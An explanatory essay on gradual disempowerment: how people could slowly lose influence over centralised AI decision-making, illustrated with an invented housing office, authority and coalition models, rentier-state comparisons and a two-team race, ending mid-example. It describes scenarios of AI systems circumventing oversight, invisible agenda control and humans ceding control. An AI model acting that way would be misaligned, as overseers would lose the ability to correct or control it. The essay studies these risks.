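# How People Could Gradually Lose Influence Over Centralised AI Decision-Making, and Why Collective Input Comes to Seem Infeasible

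## What it means to have influence over decisions made by AI

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation, without a coordinated seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept in contrast to the better-known scenario in which AI systems abruptly turn on the people who run them. In the gradual case, elections still take place and officials stay in office, but what voters and officials want has less and less effect on what happens.

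Researchers disagree about whether people will gradually lose influence over decisions made by AI, and how bad that would be. It is also unclear why people would let it happen. One possible reason is that asking people for their views comes to look too slow, too expensive or pointless, so nobody protests much when it stops. It is easy to confuse whether involving the people a decision affects is infeasible with whether it has merely come to seem so.

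### Influence and the right to decide

People have influence over a decision to the extent that it would have been different if they had wanted something different, whatever their formal rights. They can get what they want without having influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the sunrise, which people want and reliably get but do not control, because the sun would come up anyway. Similarly, if an AI system builds the park that residents would have voted for, but would have built the same park against their wishes, the residents are content but have no influence over the decision.

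Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and people can keep it after they lose influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models one way this can happen. A superior has the right to decide, and a subordinate proposes projects. The superior learns enough to judge the projects herself with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough with probability e. If she knows enough, she picks the project she prefers. If only he does, she rightly accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could lead to a much worse project. His choice therefore stands with probability (1 − E) × e, although he has no right to decide. Aghion and Tirole call this real authority. It grows when the superior is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors share the oversight.

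The algebra does not require the subordinate to be a person. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI decision support, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the sign-off. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes an informal authority that AI systems gain because users believe them more competent, whether or not they are. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), even a system that can only give advice comes to act in the world, as fast as its user stops checking the advice. The assurance that "the AI only advises" is therefore little evidence that people keep their influence over a decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a better test, which counts human approval as substantive only when the approver can inspect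 the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation.

Most people affected by a decision have no part in approving it, but they influence it in other ways. Explicit influence works through deliberate acts such as voting. Implicit influence exists because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. For example, a city that cannot run its estates without caretakers has to keep the caretakers willing enough to do the work. Few people think of this as influence, since nobody has to exercise it on purpose.

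*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) draws on the sociologist Max Weber's point that the right to issue a command does not guarantee that anyone will obey it. Human staff have never obeyed every command fully. An AI agent has no comparable tendency to resist, and the paper concludes that an agent without ambitions of its own is a "perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, permitted actions and data. A city that replaces its clerks with such agents might therefore lose the clerks' ability to delay carrying out orders.

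People can lose influence without becoming poorer. Relative disempowerment means losing one's share of influence while living well, whereas absolute disempowerment means losing even the means to secure basic needs.

### Two kinds of centralisation

Centralised AI decision-making is an arrangement in which one or a few AI systems, or the few people who run them, settle matters that many people used to settle. This definition covers two different situations. In the first, four hundred cities might all rank their housing repairs with the same freely downloadable model, each under its own instructions. The model's blind spots would affect every city, but each council would still direct its own decisions. In the second, one company might operate a different system for each city and be able to alter any of them overnight, which would give it control over decisions in all four hundred.

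*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two possible outcomes. In the first, humans as a whole lose power, as one group after another finds it worthwhile to delegate a little more to systems whose long-run plans nobody can follow. In the second, power goes to a "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors who build the systems and often move between those roles. This second outcome is usually called power concentration, meaning that a small group gains control at the expense of everyone else. An outsider may struggle to tell which is happening because, as *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* points out, AI systems can hide who controls them, and providers may keep more influence over them than they publicly acknowledge.

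An aligned AI does what a particular person or body wants, so we always have to ask who that is. A housing system aligned with its supplier, one aligned with the mayor and one aligned with the tenants could produce three different housing policies, each working as intended. Aligning AI with somebody prevents humans as a whole from losing power, but it doesn't by itself stop power from concentrating among a few of them.

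### Collective input, and four ways of calling it infeasible

Collective input is any process by which the people affected by a decision help to shape it. Common forms include elections, referendums, public consultations, hearings, petitions, surveys, and board seats for tenants or workers. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of residents studies a question over several meetings and makes recommendations. A newer form is the AI representative, an AI system that speaks or bargains for one person in a collective decision. These forms require very different amounts of time and effort. A survey might take ten minutes from each of a thousand residents, while an assembly might take several weekends from each of a hundred, so one may be feasible when the other is not.

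For Chan and colleagues, collective self-governance requires people to understand why decisions come out as they do, so counting how many people take part is not enough to measure it. By this standard, residents who vote on a budget are not governing themselves if a model turns their votes into spending without explanation.

People who call collective input infeasible can mean at least four things, the simplest being that nobody can do it. No city can poll its residents before each of ten thousand daily adjustments to its traffic lights, for example. Chin and colleagues distinguish goals that physics or probability rules out from goals that social, political and economic circumstances put out of reach. Whether the second kind is feasible depends on who you are and what resources you have. Most complaints about public participation concern these circumstances, which change over time. A moon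 landing was infeasible for most of history but had become a plausible aim by the middle of the twentieth century.

A second meaning of "infeasible" is that collective input costs too much. Whether it does depends on what the input is worth as well as its cost, and on who estimates them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and then, rationally by their own accounting, remove it. If an institution doesn't count the value of what residents know, consultation will always look like pure expense.

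The claim may instead be that those who consult will lose to rivals who don't. A company director can think consultation both possible and worth the money and still drop it, because a competitor who doesn't consult will reach the same goal sooner. Chan and colleagues give a military example, in which one force fields a system that isn't limited by the pace of human decision-making and the others feel compelled to follow. Because this obstacle comes from competitors' behaviour, a rule that bound all of them would remove it, but the same rule wouldn't help where consultation is too expensive.

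Finally, someone may mean that consulting residents would change nothing, even if the process were cheap and there were no rivals. That might be because residents would choose what the experts chose anyway, or because nobody has to act on what residents say. A report to the council could describe both cases in the same words, even though it makes sense to drop the consultation in the first case and to start listening to residents in the second.

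Each of the four claims can be true, but people can also believe it when it is false. In practice, people say one when they mean another. An official who says residents "can't" weigh in on the budget usually means that consulting them would take another two months.

### A housing office in four steps

The city in this example and its numbers are invented. Its housing office manages twelve estates and has money to refurbish three each year. Every spring, residents send in about 6,000 comments, and a handful of officials read them and choose which estates to refurbish. The elected council holds formal authority over the programme throughout.

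In the first year, the office has an AI system summarise six thousand comments in four pages. One tenant has written that the lift in her block fails only on frosty mornings, and the system merges her comment into the theme "lifts, general". Residents can still change the outcome, particularly if many of them say the same thing. So can the officials, who may read the full file at any time. Whoever wrote the instruction telling the system what counts as a theme can now influence the outcome too.

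In the second year the system also ranks the estates and passes the top five to the officials, who pick three. This is agenda control, which means shaping a decision by choosing which options the deciders see. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) lists it among the ways AI erodes human agency, along with changes in who belongs to a decisive coalition. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a choice if they all agree, whatever the rest want. The officials still choose among the five, and they could ask about the other seven, but the reasons to ask are in the comments they no longer read. Residents have influence to the extent that their comments change the ranking. The employee who decided to give cost per flat double weight has more say over the bottom seven estates than any resident or official.

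In the third year the system picks the three estates itself, and its choice takes effect after ten working days unless an official objects. Previously, the matter stayed open if no official responded.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how little the officials might notice. Suppose that in the second year they knew enough to choose for themselves 25% of the time (E = 0.25) and otherwise followed the ranking, and that the system had a usable recommendation 96% of the time (e = 0.96). The system's choice then prevailed in 72% of cases. By the third year the officials have other work, E has dropped to 0.05, and the system's choice prevails in 91% of cases. Suppose also that the system's choices are worth, on average, 90% as much to the officials as the choices they would make with full knowledge. The expected value of the results, as a share of the best attainable, is E + (1 − E) × e × 0.9, which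 falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The officials now make only a fifth as many choices themselves, but they have saved many hours and the results are only three points worse, so anyone who monitored only the results would consider the system a success.

In that third year, an official who objects in time and has grounds to do so could still change the outcome. So could the people who set the weights, the supplier, and the director of housing, who can end the arrangement. Residents can still send comments, which feed the ranking, but to stop a decision they have to find and persuade an official within ten days.

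In the fourth year forty comments arrive, and the director closes the consultation because so few people use it. The council could reopen it, voters could replace the council, and tenants could deliberately use the city's dependence on them by withholding their rent. All of these take a lot of effort for a problem with one frost-prone lift. Only the director, the officials, the supplier and whoever sets the weights can change this year's list with an ordinary day's work.

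Residents may have stopped writing because their flats were in good repair, or because writing had stopped making a difference. Forty comments fit either explanation, and with the consultation closed, the office has one fewer way of finding out which is right. If the director's reason is that consulting would change nothing, that may well be true by now, but the office made it true by what it did in years two and three.

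### Losing control without a takeover

Whether anyone in this city has lost control depends on what "loss of control" means, and writers on AI use the phrase in several senses. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves it for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By that definition, the housing office has not lost control, because the director could switch the system off today. The narrow definition suits people who plan emergency responses, and they have good reason to exclude cases like housing lists.

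Other definitions come closer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a distinction between active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, where people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also classifies scenarios by speed, from a quick, overt takeover to a loss of control that accumulates over years. By these definitions, the loss of control at the housing office is passive and slow.

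According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), older work treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, while newer work treats it as a matter of degree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines three bands based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to end. "Deviation" is low on both measures, "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to end, and "strict" loss of control is severe and lasting. The scale has no band for harm that is mild but hard to end, though a slow loss of influence could fit that description for most of its course.

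These definitions mostly describe people losing control of the AI. Chin and colleagues start instead from the people, proposing that being in control means being able to set attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Being in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and the ability to set new goals when the old ones no longer suit them. The housing office handed most of its sensing to the AI system in the first year and most of its deciding over the next two. When the consultation closed, residents also lost their routine way of telling the office that its goals were wrong.

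The definition is very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that even someone who misses a train has lost control in a small way. The definition can't separate a nuisance from a catastrophe by itself, so they also ask who is in control and at what level. In the invented city, the tenants have lost control over which estates come first, and the director may have gained some. The council has formally lost nothing and could take back the whole programme. Humanity as a whole has no central office that could lose control on a particular day. Chin and colleagues describe its loss of control as local delegations that accumulate and compound, many of which were rational when someone made them.

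A takeover has an adversary and a date, but when people lose influence gradually, there may be no clear, dramatic moment to react to, as the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warned in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). Each step in the housing office was also reversible when the officials took it. Because such steps can be reversed, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to restore their influence. The council in the example can still restore it, but would need a few clerks who know how to read 6,000 comments and residents who believe that somebody will read them.

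## The view that influence erodes without anyone seizing it

In the invented housing office, residents lost their influence in four steps. Each step saved time, and officials could have reversed any of them. People who expect gradual disempowerment think that companies, governments and audiences will take similar steps in parallel, and that eventually nobody will be able to reverse them. In their view, institutions will usually replace people with machines once machines are better and cheaper at most jobs, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

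### From whimpers to gradual disempowerment

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes sudden disasters that could end humanity's prospects, called bangs, from slow ones, called whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation survives but develops in a direction that gradually and irrevocably erases what people value. Competition alone could cause this. If groups race to settle space, for example, those that spend everything on sending out more settlers will outnumber those that spend something on living well. Bostrom thought a whimper might take a very long time, but people might have to act early because the race could be impossible to stop once it began.

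In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that people could lose influence gradually because machine learning works best on goals that can be measured, and many of the things people want are hard to measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true. As such systems take over more of the world's decisions, the goals they pursue increasingly differ from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to notice and correct the difference.

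*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies large-scale AI risks by who is responsible, starting with harms for which no one in particular is responsible. In one of its stories, companies buy AI assistants for their managers, then let the assistants replace the managers, and end up trading mostly with other automated companies. If a board holds back, its company loses business to more automated competitors. The automated companies are very productive, but they eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

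The phrase "gradual AI disempowerment" was in use by February 2024, when *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) asked on the Future of Life Institute's website whether an AI takeover could happen gradually. Kulveit and colleagues published their long paper in January 2025. That July, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presented the argument at a leading machine-learning conference, under a title that calls gradual disempowerment an existential risk. The idea had reached mainstream news by October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

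Christiano blamed bad measures, and Critch and Russell blamed diffuse responsibility. Kulveit and colleagues started by asking why large institutions serve ordinary people as well as they do. They answered that institutions have always needed people, and most of their case follows from that.

### Six claims and what they rest on

The case consists of six claims, which in plain terms are:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
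2. They do so because people have explicit influence, through votes and purchases, and implicit influence, through the work and thought they supply.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
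5. The systems affect one another, so when one of them stops serving people, it makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

If institutions serve people partly because they need them (claim 2), and AI will take over the work, then the expected drift (claim 3) follows. Automation also weakens explicit influence, because people without a wage have less to spend and so less say over what companies make. The worry about bad rewards (claim 4) is separate and would hold even if everyone kept their job, since a company that profits from an app people can't put down could use AI to make it more compulsive. The links between systems (claim 5) are also separate, and lobbying shows that they already exist.

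The final catastrophe (claim 6) needs the most support. It requires drift from one cause or the other, and links between systems strong enough that no healthy system can correct a failing one. It also requires two conditions that are not on the list, namely that AI becomes good enough to replace people nearly everywhere and that nobody manages to reverse the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on the first of these conditions, saying that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The description is fair, but the criticism has limited force, because a pause in progress would protect the jobs that machines can't yet do without restoring the influence people lost when other jobs were automated.

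Whether anyone could reverse the process is harder to judge. Sienicki and Sienicki score how much influence people have at a given time separately from how likely they are to lose it for good. People under a dictatorship may have almost no influence this year but a good chance of recovering it within a generation. Evidence that people's influence is low or falling therefore supports claim 3 but doesn't establish claim 6.

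Critics also ask why losing influence should end in catastrophe. Europe's aristocrats lost most of their power as their countries industrialised, and many of their descendants live more comfortably than their ancestors did. One sceptic estimates that feeding everyone alive costs roughly 1% of world output, and that share would fall in a richer, automated economy. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, in societies whose laws still protected their property and whose factories still needed human workers. The low cost of feeding everyone is also only reassuring if whoever controls the money has a reason to pay it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that humans would survive long in such a world and knows of no good solution.

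Whether this view is right depends almost entirely on how much of people's present influence comes from being needed. If almost all of it came from elections and courts, we could automate every job and still govern ourselves. But people in every society so far have had some implicit influence from being needed, so nobody has observed what happens when it disappears. The closest test comes from states that need their citizens less than most states do.

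### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

A modern state needs its people for money, for force and for administration, and each of these needs gives them implicit influence over it.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what wage-earners buy. A month-long general strike would cost it nearly 7 billion, so ministers have a reason to settle with the strikers. They also have a reason to keep people healthy and educated enough to earn. If AI companies came to supply 90 billion of the 100, the same strike would cost less than 1 billion. People would still have the right to strike, but ministers would have much less reason to care if they used it. Ministers would care a great deal if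 an AI company threatened to move abroad.

Rulers also need soldiers and police, who may refuse to act against a crowd that includes their neighbours. In Petrograd in early 1917, soldiers who had been firing on demonstrators mutinied and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. Even a dictator who never holds an election has to worry about what the army will tolerate. Automated security forces would remove that worry, just as obedient software agents would remove a city clerk's ability to delay orders. They would also make surveillance cheaper, so a government could find a protest's organisers before it grew large enough to test anyone's loyalty.

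Some who hold the view think that liberal democracy is a historical exception. In their view, it spread because countries with free and educated citizens grew richer and fought better than their rivals, an advantage that would disappear once machines did most of the producing and fighting. This explanation is more compatible than it seems with the objection many people would raise, that citizens won the vote by demanding it, since those demands often succeeded because citizens could stop work or because a government needed them to fight.

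The change might be harder to spot in the legal system than in any other part of administration. If AI systems draft the statutes, apply them to cases and advise people on what they mean, the law could become too long and change too often for any human lawyer to follow. Legislators could still vote on a bill, but they could understand it only through an AI summary. A tenant could still appeal against an eviction, but if she lost, she would need an AI system to find out why. As with the housing office's list of estates, people would keep their formal authority but depend on AI systems for the understanding needed to use it.

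Kulveit and colleagues predict that the state that depends least on human decisions will eventually see them as an inefficiency, or even a security risk. A conscientious official could come to this view gradually. She first notices that every human signature adds two days to a process that otherwise takes a minute. Later she notices that the people who sign can leak documents, take bribes, or fall for a message that a foreign AI system has tailored to them. She is right about this, and removing these weaknesses looks like ordinary good practice. If foreign systems can also sway voters, she might sincerely come to regard an election as a weak point in the nation's defences. *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises the predicted result as a state that is effective but has no mechanisms for democratic participation.

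No state has reached this point, so the prediction rests on a comparison with countries that live off oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from selling a natural resource and little from taxing its people. Many such governments are autocratic, and a common explanation is that rulers who don't need their people's taxes don't have to bargain with them. *Position* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text in which providers meter its use). It warns that governments will lose their incentive to look after citizens once they live off taxes on AI capital, and urges them to pass the token tax before that happens. The proposal is slightly awkward because a government that earned a lot from AI taxes would have its own reasons to want more AI.

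The comparison supports weaker conclusions than *Position* draws from it. *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens of those two countries are much better off than most of the world's people, with subsidies and public-sector jobs that oil pays for, but they have very little say in who governs them. The Gulf states are therefore evidence for relative disempowerment and against the idea that absolute disempowerment must follow from it. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a stable democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they come first. Researchers still dispute how much of the autocracy elsewhere, if any, is due to oil.

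An AI-funded state could nevertheless be worse than an oil-funded one. Oil frees a government from relying on its people for revenue, but the Gulf monarchies still share their income partly because they need people to staff the ministries, guard the palaces and refrain from revolt. A government that had automated its police and ministries as well as its revenue would no longer have those reasons to share.

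### Why the economy, culture and state fail to correct one another

If the state stopped serving people, we might hope that the economy or the culture would push back, because each of the three has restrained the others before. Governments outlawed child labour when factory owners profited from it, and newspapers have brought down governments.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the economy and culture are exposed to the same change. In the economy, people have influence as workers who can quit and as customers who can shop elsewhere, though their spending depends heavily on their wages. In culture, ideas have so far needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruins the people who hold it spreads poorly, which puts a rough limit on how harmful ideas can be. When AI systems write much of what people read, and begin to write for one another, ideas can spread without that limit. People may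 also spend more time with AI companions, and so miss some of the conversations in which they would have learned that others shared their worries.

Imagine that voters in a heavily automated country want a law to keep human workers in certain jobs. Automation has enriched the companies that would lose from the law, so they can afford more lobbying and advertising than before. The treasury depends on their taxes. The voters organise on platforms that the same companies run, and ask the companies' chatbots whether the law would work. A neighbouring country has no such law and is growing faster. The voters might still win, but automation has weakened every tool they could use to restrain it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a similar coupling between the three systems, in which elections continue while representatives ratify what algorithms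 recommend.

Anyone who judges the danger by looking at one system at a time will underestimate it, because the economy, culture and the state can fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 30% chance of ceasing to serve people. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three happening would be only 2.7%, and otherwise at least one healthy system would be left to help repair the others. If a single cause brought down all three whenever it brought down one, the chance would be 30%. The real link between the failures is presumably somewhere between these two extremes.

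Using one system to fix another also has a drawback. A state strong enough to force the largest AI companies to keep employing people could also use those companies for other purposes, so keeping the state itself under control becomes more important.

History gives some reason to doubt that these failures would all happen together. Nineteenth-century industrialists also had growing fortunes, friendly newspapers and governments that relied on them, but factory laws, trade unions and welfare states still followed. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the industrialists needed workers, who could therefore withhold their labour. That reply is reasonable, but it shows how heavily the argument depends on one factor. If reformers won mainly because they could withdraw their labour, the past tells us little about an automated future, but there is more room for hope if they won mainly by persuading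 people or because the franchise had already widened.

### Dependence that feeds on itself

The argument so far has been that institutions will need people less, but people may also come to need AI systems more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how that could happen in a short passage on the "erosion of control". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is mainly about national security, and they worry that a country could lose control of its AI without an enemy taking it.

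On this view, the erosion begins in offices, where AI systems first write emails and handle administration, then run projects, and eventually supervise departments and supply chains too complex for any person to follow. The people and firms that deal with a company run this way need AI to keep up with it, and as they speed up, the company has more reason to automate. When people try to oversee the business, they find that they can no longer understand it, so replacing the remaining managers starts to look inevitable. Anyone who then proposes consulting the staff will be told, correctly, that there isn't time, although the lack of time is a result of earlier automation.

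Dependence then becomes hard to undo. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and essential services no longer work without the systems. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which a country can't switch off without enormous harm. A military that removed its AI would also be vulnerable to one that hadn't. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each justifiable by the time or money it saved.

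People can also change physical surroundings and organisations to suit the machines. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives the example of Waymo, which first deployed its driverless taxis in a fenced-off part of suburban Phoenix because they could be reliable on its new, gridded roads and in its predictable sunshine. Skorburg thinks the unreliability of today's AI agents makes a sudden takeover unlikely for now. But he expects most attempts to make them reliable to involve rebuilding human work around what they can do, which worries him more than a rebellion. An office that had changed its forms, deadlines and job descriptions to suit an AI system would have to change them all again before people could take the work back.

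Together with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, this amounts to a change in bargaining power. In most negotiations, the side that can more easily walk away gets better terms. Tenants lose their leverage over a city when it can manage without their labour and they can't manage without its automated heating.

People can depend on a system and still control it, and the power grid is a better example of this than Hendrycks and colleagues seem to notice. Most rich countries have depended on electricity for a century, while their governments have regulated its price, broken up its monopolies and occasionally nationalised it. They could do this without being able to switch the grid off, because they had engineers who understood it and a public authority with the power to change who ran it and on what terms. An AI-run economy would be different if no human understood it well enough to give it new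 instructions, so the loss of skills matters more than the harm a shutdown would cause.

The same document also recommends that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, because rivals will. Hendrycks and colleagues want humans to keep meaningful control as this happens, but even they, who describe the trap so clearly, see no safe way for a single country to stay out of it.

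### Two teams, one of which keeps its humans in charge

In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, one defender of the thesis proposed a simple model of how competition could disadvantage groups that keep people in charge. Two teams, A and B, each consist of humans and AI systems, and both start with the humans in charge. The humans in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicts that A will survive but that its humans will no longer be running it.

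Suppose team A picks the most powerful plan available, while team B picks the most powerful plan that is sure to keep the humans in charge. Every plan B can consider is also open to A, so B's plan can't be more powerful than A's. If the teams are otherwise equal, B can draw with A but never win. Because the losing team disappears, even a tiny shortfall in power is enough to eliminate B.

Nobody on team A wanted to lose power, but they asked for something else and didn't mention keeping it. A manager who tells her AI to maximise next quarter's sales is making a similar request, and she may be right that her competitor will do so if she doesn't. The same debate produced an example with prices, in which one firm employs a person for $5,000 a month and spends another $5,000 on five AI workers, while its rival spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. If an AI worker is as productive as a person,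 investors will notice that the rival gets ten workers for what the first firm pays for six.

A sceptic replied by asking why both teams couldn't survive. The model's result depends mostly on the rule that the weaker team disappears, but companies with slightly lower profits usually stay in business, and small countries exist next to large ones. Suppose instead that neither team is eliminated. Both start with equal power, and A's grows by 10% a week, while B's grows by only 9% because B keeps its humans in charge. After 52 weeks, A has grown about 142-fold and B about 88-fold. B then has 38% of the total power, so its humans have lost some relative influence but are far from powerless.

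The sceptic also suspected that the two sides disagreed about whether human control slows a team permanently. It might slow Team B's growth every week, because people are slower than machines and always will be. Or it might only delay Team B until its AI is trustworthy enough to seek power on the humans' behalf, after which B would grow as fast as A. The table extends the invented example to cover both cases.

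| What keeping humans in charge costs team B | B's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a week while A grows 10% | 38% | 28% | 9% |
| Grows 5% a week while A grows 10% | 8% | under 1% | almost nothing |
| Loses four weeks at the start, then grows 10% like A | 41% | 41% | 41% |

No real organisation could grow by 10% a week for five years, but B's share depends only on the gap between the teams, so a slower race would follow the same pattern over a longer period. A permanent one-percentage-point reduction in growth looks harmless for a year but is ruinous within ten. A one-month delay does more damage in the first half-year, but the damage does not increase after that. Whether aligned AI would make the permanent reduction temporary is a separate and large dispute.

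Even the knockout rule is less decisive if the teams don't start level. In the sceptic's variant, B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. It spends one month trying to make its AI safe, and succeeds half the time. B still wins the race if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, so its humans win and stay in charge one time in six. If its AI had already been safe and it had not needed the extra month, they would have done so half the time. Team B's odds are poor, but in the original model it was certain to lose.

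The effect on B's humans also depends on what the teams are competing for. In the first row of the table, B's humans are 88 times as powerful after a year as they were at the start, so their relative power has fallen but their absolute power has grown. The absolute gain doesn't help them get more of anything in fixed supply. If the two teams bid for the same land and electricity, B's portion shrinks along with its share of power. B might still house its people well with 9% of the bidding power, but it might not with almost none. Competition for fixed resources is therefore the most plausible route from losing influence to losing the means to live.

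The model also assumes that everyone can tell whether Team B's humans are in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous systems. If the humans on those teams defer to the AI so much that the team's work no longer reflects human values, and the teams still win, then economically and culturally important work will drift away from what people want even though people are still doing it. Team B could accept all the disadvantages of keeping humans in their roles and still have very little human control.

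Finally, both teams decide each week whether their humans should stay in charge. Team B may start out intending to keep them in charge, but every week its members see that they have fallen further behind, and that they could stop losing ground by giving up human control. One of them will eventually point out that a team with no power can't protect anybody. An agreement binding both teams would remove that pressure, and the best time to make it is in the first few weeks, while Team A still has humans in charge who could sign it.

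## Mathematical models of the loss of influence

Nobody watching the race between the two teams could be sure whether team B's humans were really in charge. Two mathematical models from 2026 are attempts to measure this. Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, model which combinations of people and AI systems in a group could settle a decision. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models what one person loses as she follows an AI adviser more often.

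### Who could settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux build on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, which the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in work analysed by *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020). *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines a coalition as decisive for option x over option y if the group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members do, and as simply decisive if this holds for every pair of options. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

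On a hypothetical housing board of five people who decide by majority, any three members who agree can decide the outcome, but two cannot. The minimal coalitions are therefore the ten possible groups of three. Four members who agree are also decisive, but their coalition isn't minimal because one of them could leave without changing the result.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. On this board, each person belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions, every minimal coalition has three members, and all the members are human.

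Now suppose the council gives two AI systems a seat each. A majority is now four out of seven, and there are 35 minimal coalitions. Five are all human, twenty contain one AI, and ten contain both. The humans can still outvote the AIs, but four of the five must agree, where three used to be enough. If both AIs support a proposal, two humans can pass it against the wishes of the other three.

The number of minimal coalitions has more than tripled, but 30 of the 35 include an AI, so the increase alone does not show that power is spreading more widely.

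The humans' influence also falls unevenly as AIs join. With one AI on the board, 5 of 15 minimal coalitions are all human. With three AIs it is 1 of 56, and with five there are none, so the humans can't pass anything by themselves even if they all agree. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can detect such uneven changes. In this example, the share of coalitions that are all human drops most, from all to a third, when the first AI joins and the board might still think of it as a trial.

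### Three ways for people to lose the board

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as the two new board members did. In AI agenda control, an AI system determines which options people consider, as the housing office's system did when it passed only its top five estates to the officials.

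The table applies the metrics to several versions of the invented board, all of which decide by majority.

| Who decides | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three humans, after two leave | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Five humans and two AIs | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| Two humans and three AIs | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Five humans, choosing from an AI's shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 |

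No single metric detects every loss of influence. Composition does not change when two humans leave, because everyone left is human. The number and size of the coalitions are the same for five humans as for two humans and three AIs, although in the second case the AIs can pass any proposal on their own. The shortlist changes none of the metrics.

Suppose the board has money for one project, and could replace the lifts, repaint the stairwells or resurface the car park. All five members would put the lifts first. An AI system prepares a shortlist of two that leaves out the lifts, and the board votes three to two for the stairwells. Only humans voted, and the majority got the option it preferred from the shortlist, but every member would have preferred to replace the lifts.

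An evaluator can't tell from a voting rule how much influence an AI system has through shortlisting the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow's question about how to combine preferences arises only after someone has fixed the people and the alternatives. The evaluator could include this influence by counting coalitions over the full list of projects. No group of humans can get new lifts unless the AI system shortlists that project, so the system belongs to every coalition that can secure the lifts. But the evaluator would need to know the full list, and Boudreaux told RAND that agenda control would be "practically invisible" because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded.

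A shortlist can decide the result even when the members have no shared favourite. Imagine that their preferences are:

- two members prefer the lifts, then the stairwells, then the car park
- two prefer the stairwells, then the car park, then the lifts
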